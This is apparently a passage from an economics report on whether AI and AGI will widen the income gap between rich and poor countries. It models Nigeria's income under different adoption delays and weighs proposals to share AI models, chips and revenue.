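The Council reports that the price of AI at a given level of performance falls by a factor of at least nine each year. At that rate, AI becomes cheaper than a Filipino worker only ten months after it becomes cheaper than a worker who earns six times as much. The full cost of using AI falls more slowly, because companies also have to connect it to their systems and deal with its mistakes. If that cost halves every year, the delay is 2.6 years.

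Early evidence from the United States on whether AI reduces employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whom the Council cites, found falling employment among young workers in programming and customer service, services that India and the Philippines export. Other researchers found no link between exposure to AI and unemployment.

Workers can also keep their jobs if lower prices lead customers to buy more of what they produce. If AI triples each employee's output, demand must also triple for employment to stay the same. That seems possible for software, since many businesses want programs they cannot afford today. It seems less likely for call centres, because few people will ring their bank three times as often. On this reasoning, jobs are more at risk in the Philippines, which relies more on call centres, than in India, which relies more on software.

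When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the bank and its AI supplier share the savings, and the Philippines loses export income. If the call centre's owner buys the AI and keeps the contract, some of the gain stays in the Philippines, but many of the workers still lose their jobs. Governments could tax the winners to support these workers. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) point out in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* that such redistribution reduces efficiency, by an amount that depends on a country's public finances and the age of its population.

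Countries that mainly buy skilled services are in a better position. A small exporter in Senegal that could never afford a lawyer or an accountant may now get much of the same help from AI for a few dollars.

### Catch-up growth after AGI

AGI could widen the gap much more if it made rich economies grow several times as fast as they do now, though most economists do not expect this. Adopting AI a few years late would then set a poor country back more than a similar delay ever has, because the same lag in years produces a larger ratio between incomes when growth is faster.

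Nigeria has more than 200 million people, most of them poor. Suppose income per person in the leading economies starts growing by 15 per cent a year, the rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario, while Nigeria's grows by 4 per cent until AI takes hold there and by 15 per cent after that.

| Nigeria's delay | Its income after 20 years, compared with today | Growth in the gap with the leaders |
|---|---|---|
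| None | 16 times | none |
| 5 years | 9.9 times | 1.7-fold |
| 10 years | 6.0 times | 2.7-fold |
| 20 years | 2.2 times | 7.5-fold |

With a 20-year delay, the ratio between the leaders' income and Nigeria's would grow about twice as much as the gap between Western countries and the rest did from 1820 to 2000. Nigerians would still be better off than today in every row, but each year cut from the delay would make their income about 11 per cent higher in every later year. Catch-up growth after AGI is arguably one of the most important problems in development, because few policies do as much for so many people as shortening the delay would, and extra income matters most to people who have little.

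Poor countries could plausibly adopt robots much later than rich ones, because replacing a worker saves little where wages are low. If the cost of a robot's work halves every three years, and wages in one country are 15 times lower than in another, robots become worth buying there almost 12 years later. Poor countries also pay higher interest, and investors may prefer the booming rich economies, as they do in Alonso and colleagues' model. If robots made clothes more cheaply than people anywhere could, a country like Nigeria could not begin to industrialise by exporting clothes, the way Japan and South Korea did. Alonso and colleagues expect Africa to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force up to 2030, and warn that robots may take the jobs those new workers were counting on.

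The delay could also be shorter. AI can supply skills that poor countries lack. A Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find experienced engineers might run well with ordinary technicians and AI guidance on the process. Nigeria could catch up quickly if the growth came mainly from new ideas, which others can copy for little money, rather than from expensive machines. Rapid growth elsewhere would also raise demand for minerals and energy, though people in countries that export these have often received little of the money.

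The table's assumption that Nigeria eventually grows as fast as the leaders may be too optimistic. Comin and Mestieri found that many countries never used earlier technologies as intensively as the West did. If AI follows that pattern, the gap will keep growing after the delay ends. But the calculation no longer holds if AI cannot do physical work, because rich countries would then grow more slowly and poor countries could still sell manual labor.

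### Sharing models, chips and money

People who want to prevent a new divergence propose that the leading countries and companies share their models, compute or income from AI. Some of these proposals have progressed much further than others.

Companies have already shared many models, and anyone in Nigeria can download a Chinese open-weight one, but no developer has to release its next model. Access to American cloud models is even less secure because the developer can switch them off, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026.

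A free model also does little for a company that does not know how to use it. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, are most concerned about countries below a threshold of education and skills. They recommend making AI cheaper to learn and apply there, rather than focusing only on access. Cerutti and colleagues tested a similar idea by raising each poorer country's preparedness to the level of the best in its group. The gap between regions shrank but remained large.

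Sharing compute would be worth a lot to countries that would otherwise be short of it. In another of Cerutti and colleagues' scenarios, low-income countries and emerging markets other than China get only half the benefit of AI because they lack chips and data, which reduces their output gain by about 1 percentage point. These countries produce about 17 per cent of world output, so they would lose about $170 billion a year, not far below the roughly $200 billion that rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024.

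American policy has moved partly towards this scenario, since most chips bound for some emerging markets, such as Indonesia and Brazil, now need an American licence. The firm commitments that the Council lists bring money to the United States. The European Union has promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, and the United Arab Emirates has promised to invest $1.4 trillion there, partly in AI.

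Revenue sharing is the least advanced. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Its main attraction is that the promise costs little today, when nobody knows which company will make such profits, but it would also raise no money today. If the threshold were 1 per cent of world output, or about $1 trillion a year, even Nvidia would be far below it, with profits of about $260 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate.

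Governments have a poor record with promises of this kind. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid, and most have never reached it. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, but the employees choose where that money goes, and the gifts give poor countries no claim on the company's future income.

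Owning shares in AI companies, as Qatar does in Anthropic, would give poorer countries a claim on the profits. The countries most likely to fall behind have the least money to invest, so someone else would have to buy the shares for them before the profits arrive.
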